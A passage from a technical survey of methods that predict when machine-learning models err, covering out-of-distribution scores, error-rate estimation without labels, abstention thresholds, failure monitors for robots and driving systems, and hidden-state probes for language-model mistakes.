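That was the state of the field in 2023. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* has since used the same protocol to compare 22 scores, many of them newer. It groups the outside collections into near, middle and far by how much their CLIP features differ from those of the training images. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

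MSP and similar scores are still the best at detecting ordinary mistakes, but on new classes, other scores overtake them closer to the training data than the 2023 results suggested. With convolutional networks, the energy score and the maximum logit do best on the near collections, while scores based on distances or directions in feature space do best on those farther away. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores on the middle and far groups are mostly those that measure how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

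All the outside datasets in this study contain new classes, so its results don't change the FD-Shifts findings on corruption and unseen sub-classes. For those shifts, the best evidence of progress is Shin and Kim's small but consistent gain over MSP with CANARY.

The best score depends on the network and the shift, but a user has to pick one before knowing what inputs will arrive. *A Systematic Analysis* therefore tries to predict the good scores from the network alone, using eight measurements of how tightly the training features cluster around their class means and how well those means line up with the last layer's weights. It fits a simple model on one convolutional design, VGG-13, and then uses that model to shortlist scores for another, ResNet-18.

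The result is a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores. The study defines regret as the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. For near, middle and far shifts, the shortlist's regret was 55%, 75% and 80% lower than that of the best single fixed score. But this comparison favors the shortlist because it counts only the best of its eight scores, and a user would still have to choose among them. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer comparison. Their regret, in thousandths of AUGRC, was 1.46, 1.38 and 1.43, against 0.93, 0.88 and 0.50 for the recommended shortlists. So the measurements are informative, but less so than the comparison with a single score implies. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the recommendations did about as well as random shortlists.

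### One score for unfamiliarity and another for error

Another option, proposed by Li and colleagues, is to use separate scores for detecting mistakes and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In their main tests, they use maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect mistakes and pair it with a range of OOD scores.

The table shows AURC in thousandths on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, for MSP alone and for MSP combined with whichever second score helped most.

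| Network | Outsiders | MSP alone | With a second score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | near | 202 | 196 | SIRC |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | far | 368 | 313 | Gram |
| DeiT-B on ImageNet | near | 241 | 226 | Mahalanobis |
| DeiT-B on ImageNet | far | 98 | 77 | Mahalanobis |
| DINOv3 on ImageNet | near | 168 | 146 | ReAct |
| DINOv3 on ImageNet | far | 48 | 39 | ReAct |

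The Gram score, which detects unusual correlations among activations, had an AURC of 549 when used alone on CIFAR-100 with far outsiders, the worst of all the scores. Yet it was the best partner for MSP. A score that ranks ordinary mistakes badly can still reject obvious outsiders, and the pairing uses it only for that, leaving the ranking to MSP.

Li and colleagues conclude that a second score helps a lot against far outsiders but only marginally against near ones. The CIFAR-100 rows fit this conclusion, with reductions of 15% for far outsiders and 3% for near ones. DINOv3 fits it less well, since its reduction is 13% even for near outsiders. DINOv3 is a large vision transformer that was trained on a very broad collection of images before being fine-tuned on ImageNet, so its features may contain more of the information that distinguishes unfamiliar objects from one another.

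All these figures rely on thresholds picked on the test data, but Li and colleagues also ran one experiment without that advantage. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar images, then tested it with handwritten digits instead. They measured F1, a score that rises with both the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

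| Thresholds chosen on | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 outsiders | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| the test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Adding the second score still improved on MSP alone by 1.6 points. Using the wrong thresholds lowered performance by 5.9 points. When the two scores were used together, the best threshold for MSP was 0.927 with one set of unfamiliar inputs and 0.371 with the other, so setting it in advance means guessing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

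In the hardest case, near outsiders for CIFAR-100, better training also helped more than adding a second score. With a recipe that combines stronger image augmentation with changes to the optimisation, MSP alone improved from 202 to 173. Part of this gain comes from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, but that still helps a user who wants fewer accepted errors.

### The dispute over OOD detection

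*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are hard to detect because of the features the network has learned, not because better scores are lacking. If a network has learned only to tell cars from trucks, and a dog happens to share the truck's features, no score computed from those features can distinguish the dog from a truck.

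To estimate how much information the features lack, the study trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on the features of both ImageNet images and out-of-distribution images. A real detector never gets to train on the out-of-distribution images it has to detect. The oracle still couldn't fully separate the two groups. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a dataset chosen to be difficult.

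Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they can't identify the most useful directions in feature space. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding them requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others.

Scores based on the logits have a different problem. They measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and this can be high for a familiar image and low for an unfamiliar one. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects get low confidence, but pictures of striped textures got about the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

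The study goes through the usual remedies too:

- Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure uncertainty about the weights. With enough familiar data that uncertainty vanishes, but new classes don't.
- Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure on a collection of outsiders. It improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift.
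- An extra "anything else" class works if the outsiders resemble the examples in training. A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.

The argument that a classifier's features can't be expected to reliably detect new classes is convincing. It matters less for predicting errors, because a network's low confidence on an ambiguous photograph of a familiar class is a false alarm for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector but a useful warning for an error predictor. Inputs from new classes that the network classifies with high confidence remain a problem for both.

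The best defence of OOD detection is that an imperfect filter can still be useful. Li and colleagues' second scores removed real errors, especially on inputs far from the training data. The missing 5 points are also not a strict limit, because the oracle draws a flat boundary through feature space. A method such as nearest-neighbour distance could in principle separate groups that no flat boundary can. *Wrong Questions* also acknowledges that training on more varied data generally improves detection, although slowly in the difficult cases.

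The reply is much weaker under covariate shift, where rejecting an unfamiliar image often means rejecting a right answer. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, give a clear example with radar images. They trained networks on synthetic images with heavy random noise added, and flagged any image whose nearest-neighbour distance exceeded that of about 99% of such noisy images. They report four networks in detail:

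| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, without the added noise | 48–92% | high |
| Real radar images | 16–32% | lower than on the synthetic images |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | reduced |
| Photographs of objects, pure noise | 100% | no right label exists |

The networks classified the clean synthetic images more accurately than the real ones, even though the detector flagged the synthetic images far more often. On the images from the higher angle, the most accurate network was also the one for which the detector flagged the most images. But the detector made no errors on photographs and noise. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score therefore seems useful for screening out inputs that have no right label, with maximum softmax probability (MSP) or a similar score used to predict errors on the rest.

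### Estimating the error rate without labels

Deciding whether to keep using a network in a new setting requires only its average error rate there, not a judgement about each prediction. This rate can be estimated from the network's average confidence on unlabelled images from the new setting, which are usually easy to collect. The estimate tends to be too low, because a network calibrated on familiar data is rarely calibrated on shifted data.

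Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead. It has two steps:

1. On labelled familiar images, find the threshold t for which the share of images with confidence below t equals the network's error rate.
2. On the unlabelled new images, take the share with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

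Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 familiar images wrong, and 20 of its 100 confidences are below 0.70. The threshold t is then 0.70, because the number of images below it must equal the number of errors. The 20 images below the threshold don't have to be the 20 that the network got wrong. If the network's confidence is below 0.70 on 35 of 100 new images, the estimated error rate on those images is 35%.

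Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many shifted data sets. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. In the third column, the estimate is the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
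| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 17 animal categories, familiar sub-classes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| 17 animal categories, unseen sub-classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| 26 object categories, unseen sub-classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row. Its error of 2 to 4 points on corrupted or newly collected images is small enough for many decisions, but its error of 15 or 20 points on unseen sub-classes is too large. A version that uses entropy instead of MSP did better on the sub-classes, but was still off by 11 and 18 points.

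Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different labels, and so with different error rates. For example, a program might label a scan "ill" if it shows a shadow and "healthy" if it doesn't. In training, half the patients are ill. Shadows appear on 60% of the ill patients' scans and 10% of the healthy patients' scans, so 35% of all scans show a shadow, and the program is wrong 25% of the time.

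At a new clinic, half of all scans show a shadow. One explanation is that more of the patients are ill, while the illness looks the same on scans as before. In that case 80% of them must be ill, and the program is wrong 34% of the time, mostly because it misses ill patients without a shadow. Another explanation is that shadows are more common but indicate illness as reliably as before, in which case the program is wrong about 23% of the time. The unlabelled scans look identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error rate computed from them must be wrong in at least one.

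ATC assumes that the share of new images below its threshold still equals the error rate. Garg and colleagues use a small model with one reliable clue and one misleading one to study when this holds. In a simple version, a classifier tells cows from camels by the animal's shape. The shape gives the right animal a lead of 0 to 10 points, with all values equally likely. The background then adds 2 points for the animal that usually stands on it.

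In training, the background points to the wrong animal in 10% of photographs. The classifier errs on the 20% of these in which the shape is worth less than 2 points, so its overall error rate is 2%. The winner's lead is below 1 point when the background misleads and the shape is worth between 1 and 3 points, which also happens in 2% of photographs. Because the two rates match, ATC sets its threshold at a lead of 1 point.

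If the background is misleading in half the photographs, the true error rate rises to 10%, and so does ATC's estimate. But if the animals are also harder to make out, so that shape is worth at most 2.5 points, the true error rate is 40% and the estimate is only 30%. Many of the mistakes now have a lead of more than 1 point, and too few right answers have a lead below 1 point to balance them.

Inputs from new classes would violate the assumption more severely. Every answer would be wrong, but ATC would count the confident ones as correct, and its estimated error rate on Hein and colleagues' scaled-up inputs could be close to zero.

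Labelling a small sample avoids the assumption. If the true error rate is 20%, labelling 200 randomly chosen images from the new setting gives an estimate that is typically off by 2 or 3 points, whatever the kind of shift. That is about as accurate as ATC in its best cases, and far more accurate than ATC on unseen sub-classes. ATC is most useful where labels are very expensive or the setting changes too quickly for labelling to keep up.

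## Deciding when to trust a prediction and when to abstain

Using a score to decide when to abstain requires choosing a threshold and deciding what happens to the predictions below it. AUROC and AURC don't help much in choosing the threshold, because the right one depends on how much worse a mistake is than an abstention.

### Chow's rule

The classic answer comes from C. K. Chow, who published papers on character recognition and the reject option in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Chow's rule is to abstain when that is at least as much as abstaining costs:

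abstain if p ≤ 1 − c

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of classes and lets c vary by input.

The confidence threshold for answering depends only on c, the harm of abstaining divided by the harm of a wrong answer. If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as sending a scan to a radiologist, c is 0.02, and the program should answer only when it assigns its answer a probability above 98%. In a two-class problem, abstaining is never better than answering if c is 0.5 or more, because one class always has a probability of at least 50%.

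The rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. Suppose a network is right on only 70% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. If c, the loss from abstaining, is 0.2, the rule accepts all of these predictions, and the average loss is 0.3 instead of 0.2. Fumera and colleagues proposed using a separate threshold for each class.

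The score only has to be accurate about which side of the threshold a prediction falls on, so full calibration isn't necessary. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that when c is 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8, the rule accepts a prediction whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### When someone may have altered the input

Li and Li extend this reasoning to inputs that an attacker may have changed. Their rule is to predict if the expected error is below the cost of abstaining, e_a:

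P(normal) × P(wrong, if normal) + P(altered) × e_q < e_a

Here e_q is the error rate on altered inputs. The cascade detector estimates the chance that an input has been altered, and softmax estimates the chance of an ordinary mistake. Without a better estimate of e_q, the suggested value is the error rate of random guessing, which is (C − 1)/C for C classes, or 99.9% for a thousand classes.

Take an image with a 5% chance of an ordinary mistake, and let abstaining cost 0.2:

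| Chance of alteration | Expected cost of predicting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.145 | predict |
| 30% | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.999 = 0.335 | abstain |

The decision changes from trusting the prediction to abstaining when the chance of tampering reaches about 16%. For an image with a 15% chance of an ordinary mistake, it changes at about 6%, so a much smaller chance of tampering is enough reason to abstain when the prediction is already doubtful.

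Random guessing is a poor model of an attack when there are few classes. With two classes, it gives an e_q of 50%, and the expected cost in the second row falls to 0.185, low enough to predict under the rule. But an attacker who succeeds every time raises e_q to 100% and the cost back to 0.335. It seems safer to set e_q near 100% regardless of the number of classes.

The chance that an image was altered also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of normal and altered images outputs a 30% chance that an image was altered. If only one image in a thousand is altered in actual use, the true chance is only about 0.04%. Using the detector's output in the rule without correcting for this difference would lead to far too many abstentions.

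Li and Li tried the rule on such an even mix, with 2,000 normal photographs and 2,000 images altered by DeepFool. A ResNet-50 that never abstained got slightly under half of them right. With a low penalty for abstaining, the system abstained on every altered image but also on many normal ones. With a higher penalty, it accepted more normal images but also some altered ones. Accuracy on the accepted normal images rose as the system abstained more, so it was also rejecting some ordinary mistakes. This improvement may come entirely from the softmax probabilities, since the test doesn't separate their contribution from the detector's.

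### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Often nobody can put a number on the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of disengaging an autopilot, and let the user name a tolerable error rate instead. Their procedure needs a trained classifier, any confidence score, and m labelled images that the classifier didn't train on:

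1. Choose a target error rate r* and a small probability δ of missing it.
2. Sort the images by confidence and try the middle one's confidence as the threshold.
3. Count the accepted images, n, and the mistakes among them, k. From these, compute an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the range each time, for log₂ m tries, rounded up.

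The bound b is the solution of:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k mistakes or fewer if the true error rate were b, so b is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few mistakes. The procedure divides δ by the number of tries because each try is another chance for the bound to be wrong by luck.

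With 25,000 images and δ at 0.001, there are 15 tries. If a threshold accepts 400 images and the network classifies them all correctly, the bound on the error rate is 2.4%, above a 2% target. Meeting that target would take 476 accepted images with no mistakes.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP as the score, set δ to 0.001, and then checked each threshold on a second set of images. In the top-5 task, the network gets five guesses per image.

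| Task | Coverage at a 2% target | Actual error | Coverage at a 5% target | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 59.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 4.6% |

Their best-known result is in the last row, where a ResNet-50 meets the 2% target with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the images. With only one guess per image, it can answer for about a quarter of them.

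The bound is valid for any score, but a bad score lowers coverage or makes the target unreachable. The bound applies to the average over all accepted predictions, so the error rate for a particular kind of image can be much higher.

### The same threshold on different data

The proof assumes that the held-out images and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a threshold accepts 900 familiar images with 18 mistakes, or 2%. If 100 images of new classes are added and the network is confident enough to accept 30 of them, all 30 are mistakes. The error rate rises to 48 out of 930, or 5.2%, and the procedure gives no warning. Blur or noise can also raise the error rate without warning, by making the network wrong more often at the same confidence.

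Jaeger and colleagues tested this in an appendix, with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They set thresholds for a target error rate of 15% at several values of δ, then measured how far the actual error rate exceeded the target. On ordinary test images the excess was negligible. As they corrupted the images more heavily, the guarantees failed in order of δ. They call guarantees under unknown shift an open problem, but suggest that a smaller δ might partly offset an expected shift.

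I would put little weight on that suggestion if the held-out set is large.

The margin set by δ protects against an unlucky sample and shrinks as the sample grows. By a rough calculation, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the procedure about 2 percentage points stricter when 700 held-out images pass the threshold, but only 0.4 points when 17,500 do. Labelling some images from the new setting and rerunning the procedure addresses the shift itself.

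### Robots that act on predicted failures

A robot can't always decline to answer, because it may be moving. In *Introspective Perception*, a drone flew through a dense forest using one forward-facing camera to judge depth. A second network used the same video to estimate how likely the depth map was to mislead the drone. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone broke off its plan and moved sideways or up and down for about three seconds at a time until the score fell. The designers chose these movements because rotation and sudden changes of exposure were known to spoil the depth estimates. The drone averaged over 1,000 metres between interventions by the safety pilot. The warnings often came with overexposed images, quick turns and open ground, which the training data lacked.

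In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021), a wheeled robot plans around its likely failures instead of reacting to them. One network finds image patches where the robot's stereo cameras are likely to misjudge depth, such as blank walls and reflective surfaces. Another estimates whether those patches will lead to a failure. The planner then weighs travel time against the risk of failure, much as Chow's rule weighs abstaining against the risk of error. If a 60-second route has a 20% chance of a failure that takes 300 seconds to fix, its expected time is 120 seconds, so a safe 90-second detour is better.

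They compared this with a planner that learns only from where the robot has already failed:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed when predicting failures | Completed when learning from past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% |

In the two real settings, the robot that predicted failures avoided all 14 unrecoverable failures, such as collisions, while the other robot avoided 8. The numbers are small, but the result is impressive because the second network recognised only a little over 70% of failures in simulation. Most of the failures it missed had causes that looked unlike anything in its training data.

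Both systems judge the camera images, so neither uses introspection in the strict sense. *SAFE* (2025) does, because it reads the internal features of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It outputs one score for how likely the task is to fail, and the robot can then stop, backtrack or ask for help. *SAFE* learns from successful and failed attempts, and was tested on tasks that were not in its training data.

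Such detectors often set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, derives a guarantee from held-out examples. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses only successful runs of a two-armed robot, taking the highest smoothed score in each and setting the threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful runs would trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. According to the paper, even this guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use, because successive measurements are correlated, hardware wears out and sensors drift. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to address failure detection under shift.

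### Monitoring perception in cars

When a car's object detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives the same output as for an empty road. Several recent monitors therefore try to predict missed objects. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, take activations from four depths of a detector and train a small transformer to predict whether the detector has missed at least one vehicle or person in the frame. They suggest that an alarm could trigger a request for the driver to take over or a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. They tested the monitor on recorded images from two collections, KITTI and the more varied BDD100K, with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN:

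| Images and detector | AUROC, confidence scores only | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, four layers | Error frames missed, last layer | Error frames missed, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

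Using four layers gives the best AUROC in every case, but the gain over plain confidence scores nearly disappears on BDD100K. In the first row, the monitor with the better AUROC misses over three times as many error frames at its chosen threshold. A monitor that flags every frame misses none, so missed frames alone don't show which monitor is better.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, question whether the hidden layers are needed at all. They studied VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. It failed on 31.4% of 5,119 test frames, meaning that its planned path strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's or hit something the driver's path avoided. They then removed the 20% of frames that each monitor rated riskiest:

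| What the monitor sees | AUROC | Failures among the remaining frames |
|---|---|---|
| VAD's hidden planning features | 0.844 | 20.0% |
| The car's motion, the driving command and the planned path | 0.900 | 17.1% |
| All of these | 0.890 | 17.6% |

Adding the hidden features to the second monitor brought no measurable benefit, either for the first network or for a second one that maps lanes. This resembles Shin and Kim's finding that MSP already contains most of the information in a feature distance. Advani and colleagues used simple monitors on two networks, so other setups might still get something useful from the hidden features. But Keser and Knoll compared their method only with confidence scores, and a monitor that also used the size and position of the detected objects might have been harder to outperform.

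Even perfect ranking would have left a failure rate of 14.2% after removing a fifth of the frames. The second monitor comes fairly close to that rate, so the remaining problem is mostly that VAD fails too often for abstention to fix.

Some monitors score well mainly because they detect situations where errors are common. Advani and colleagues tested how well monitors predict that VAD, a driving model, will head in the wrong direction. These errors are much more common in turns, so the driving command alone, such as "turn left", gave an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A driver can do little with an alarm that mainly detects turns.

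Deciding when to abstain is even harder on unfamiliar scenes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare a person detector's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and reject images where the two don't match. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images, up from 64.3% without the monitor. They then tested the same threshold on six kinds of unfamiliar images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather. The detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted bad-weather images, but only 34.2% on average across all six kinds. A nearest-neighbour monitor averaged 32.8%, only 1.4 points lower, compared with a gap of 19 points on ordinary images.

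The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with several levels of response. If one of several AI perception systems disagrees with the rest, the car ignores that system. If a monitor detects an unfamiliar object, the car switches to a simpler program without AI, which groups laser measurements and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If that isn't enough, the car can make an emergency stop or hand over to a remote operator. Under Chow's rule, a good fallback lowers the penalty for abstaining, so the car can stop relying on its main system more readily.

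### What abstaining costs

Coverage can fall very low. With a target error rate of 2%, Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-100 classifier abstained on 79% of images, which would leave most of the work to people. In a car, a planner that makes two decisions a second and abstains on 20% of them abstains 24 times a minute, which is too often for a driver to take over each time.

False alarms also add up quickly. At ten pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. Zimmermann and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent alarms, and try to reduce it by not raising an alarm for unfamiliar scenes in which the detector still finds everyone. *TRIM* (2026) instead looks at several frames before raising an alarm, for a detector that uses laser scans. It separated failures from successes better than an otherwise matched monitor that looked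 at one frame at a time.

Abstaining can also make things worse for some groups while the average improves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an insidious failure, because the system appears to be working well to anyone who checks only the average. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Images | Wrong before | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
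| A | 900 | 45 (5%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 850 | 23 (2.7%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but for group B it rises from 20% to 30%. The network makes its mistakes on group B with high confidence, so the threshold removes mostly correct answers there. The same paper found that abstention can work well when the classifier starts out equally accurate on every group. Otherwise, a user can run Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure separately for each group, if someone has identified the groups and labelled enough images of each. A 2% target at δ = 0.001 requires several hundred accepted images per group, even if the network classifies them all correctly.

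## Predicting wrong answers from a language model's hidden states

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, it computes a list of activations at every layer, called a hidden state, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. It then converts the top layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, much like a classifier whose classes are tokens. Token probabilities are an awkward guide to whether the whole answer is wrong, since they can be low just because the same correct fact can be phrased in several ways.

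### What counts as a wrong answer

Predicting errors in text requires a definition of an error. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) uses two. Its reading-comprehension questions have short answers, so a reply counts as wrong if it doesn't match a reference answer and shares too few words with it. For open medical questions, a second language model grades the reply by comparing it with a reference. The second model also makes mistakes, and a probe trained on its grades learns to predict those grades rather than whether the reply is actually wrong.

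Researchers who predict wrong answers must decide how to count refusals. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked the small open model Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and got 235 right answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. If they count refusals as errors, a probe can score well by predicting refusals, which anyone can recognise by reading the model's output.

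A limit on answer length can create errors. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), 61% of a model's answers to school maths problems were marked correct when the limit was 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers from which a program could extract a result were correct. Many of the errors at 224 tokens were answers that the limit had cut off, so a probe trained on them would partly learn to predict long answers.

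### Before, during or after the answer

A probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. This takes one pass over the question, and a system could then send a question the model is likely to get wrong to a search engine or a person. But if the model samples its answers, it may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. A score computed before the answer is the same both times, so at best it estimates the chance of a correct answer.

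Reading hidden states during reasoning could make it possible to stop a failing attempt early. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes two ways to label an unfinished attempt. One uses whether the attempt's final answer was right. The other has the model continue from that point many times and uses the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If 6 of 10 continuations are right, the label is 0.6, even if the original attempt failed.

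A probe run after the model answers can also use the text of the answer, but the system must first generate all of it. Kadavath and colleagues studied predictions made both before and after an answer is written in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts from the question whether the model can answer it. P(True) is the model's own estimate of the probability that a proposed answer is true.

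Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, needs no access to hidden states. It samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. If four of five answers are "Paris" in different words and one is "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all five name different cities, it is 1.61, which suggests that the model is guessing. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero, so the method misses consistent errors. It also takes more computation, because the model must answer each question several times. Kossen and colleagues later trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, which avoids the repeated sampling.

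### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the most common kind, logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, Yuan and colleagues ran each language model on 100 maths problems, set y to 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and minimised:

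L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + ‖w‖² / (2C)

The first part of the loss is binary cross-entropy. The second part penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. Without a penalty, a probe with 2,000 weights could fit 100 labelled answers perfectly and still be useless on new ones. They trained a probe on each of several layers, without changing the language model, and kept the one that did best on problems held out in turn.

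Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler method with no optimisation. They average the hidden states of the questions a model answered correctly, average those of the questions it got wrong, and take the difference:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and μ is (2.5, 0). A new question with hidden state (3.1, 0.8) gets a score of (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 5 = 1, so it falls slightly on the right-answer side of the midpoint.

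### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reading the hidden state at the end of the question. They trained it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other question sets without retraining.

They compared it with two alternatives. One, called an assessor, is a classifier that uses only the question. It is trained on embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, which summarise the question's meaning in 3,072 numbers. The other is the percentage confidence that the tested model reports when asked. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

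| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the assessor did slightly better than the probe, so the question's content was enough to predict errors there. The probe usually did better on the other factual sets, which is fairly good evidence that a model's hidden states contain information about what that particular model can answer that is missing from a general summary of the question.

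The scores may reflect how familiar a name is. When the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But one of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Familiarity is a useful clue to whether a model knows a fact, but it can't reveal a mistake about someone famous.

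Some of the AUROC also comes from "I don't know" replies, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Questions that got this reply had the lowest scores.

The probe did well on simple arithmetic and failed only on word problems that take several steps, although the paper describes it as failing on mathematical reasoning. One explanation is that recalling a fact and solving a problem depend on different features, which fits the finding that the directions learned from different data sets were mostly close to perpendicular. Another explanation is that success on a word problem depends partly on steps the model hasn't yet written. This can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained and tested on the same data set predicted errors reasonably well, even on word problems.

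### Moving a probe to other data

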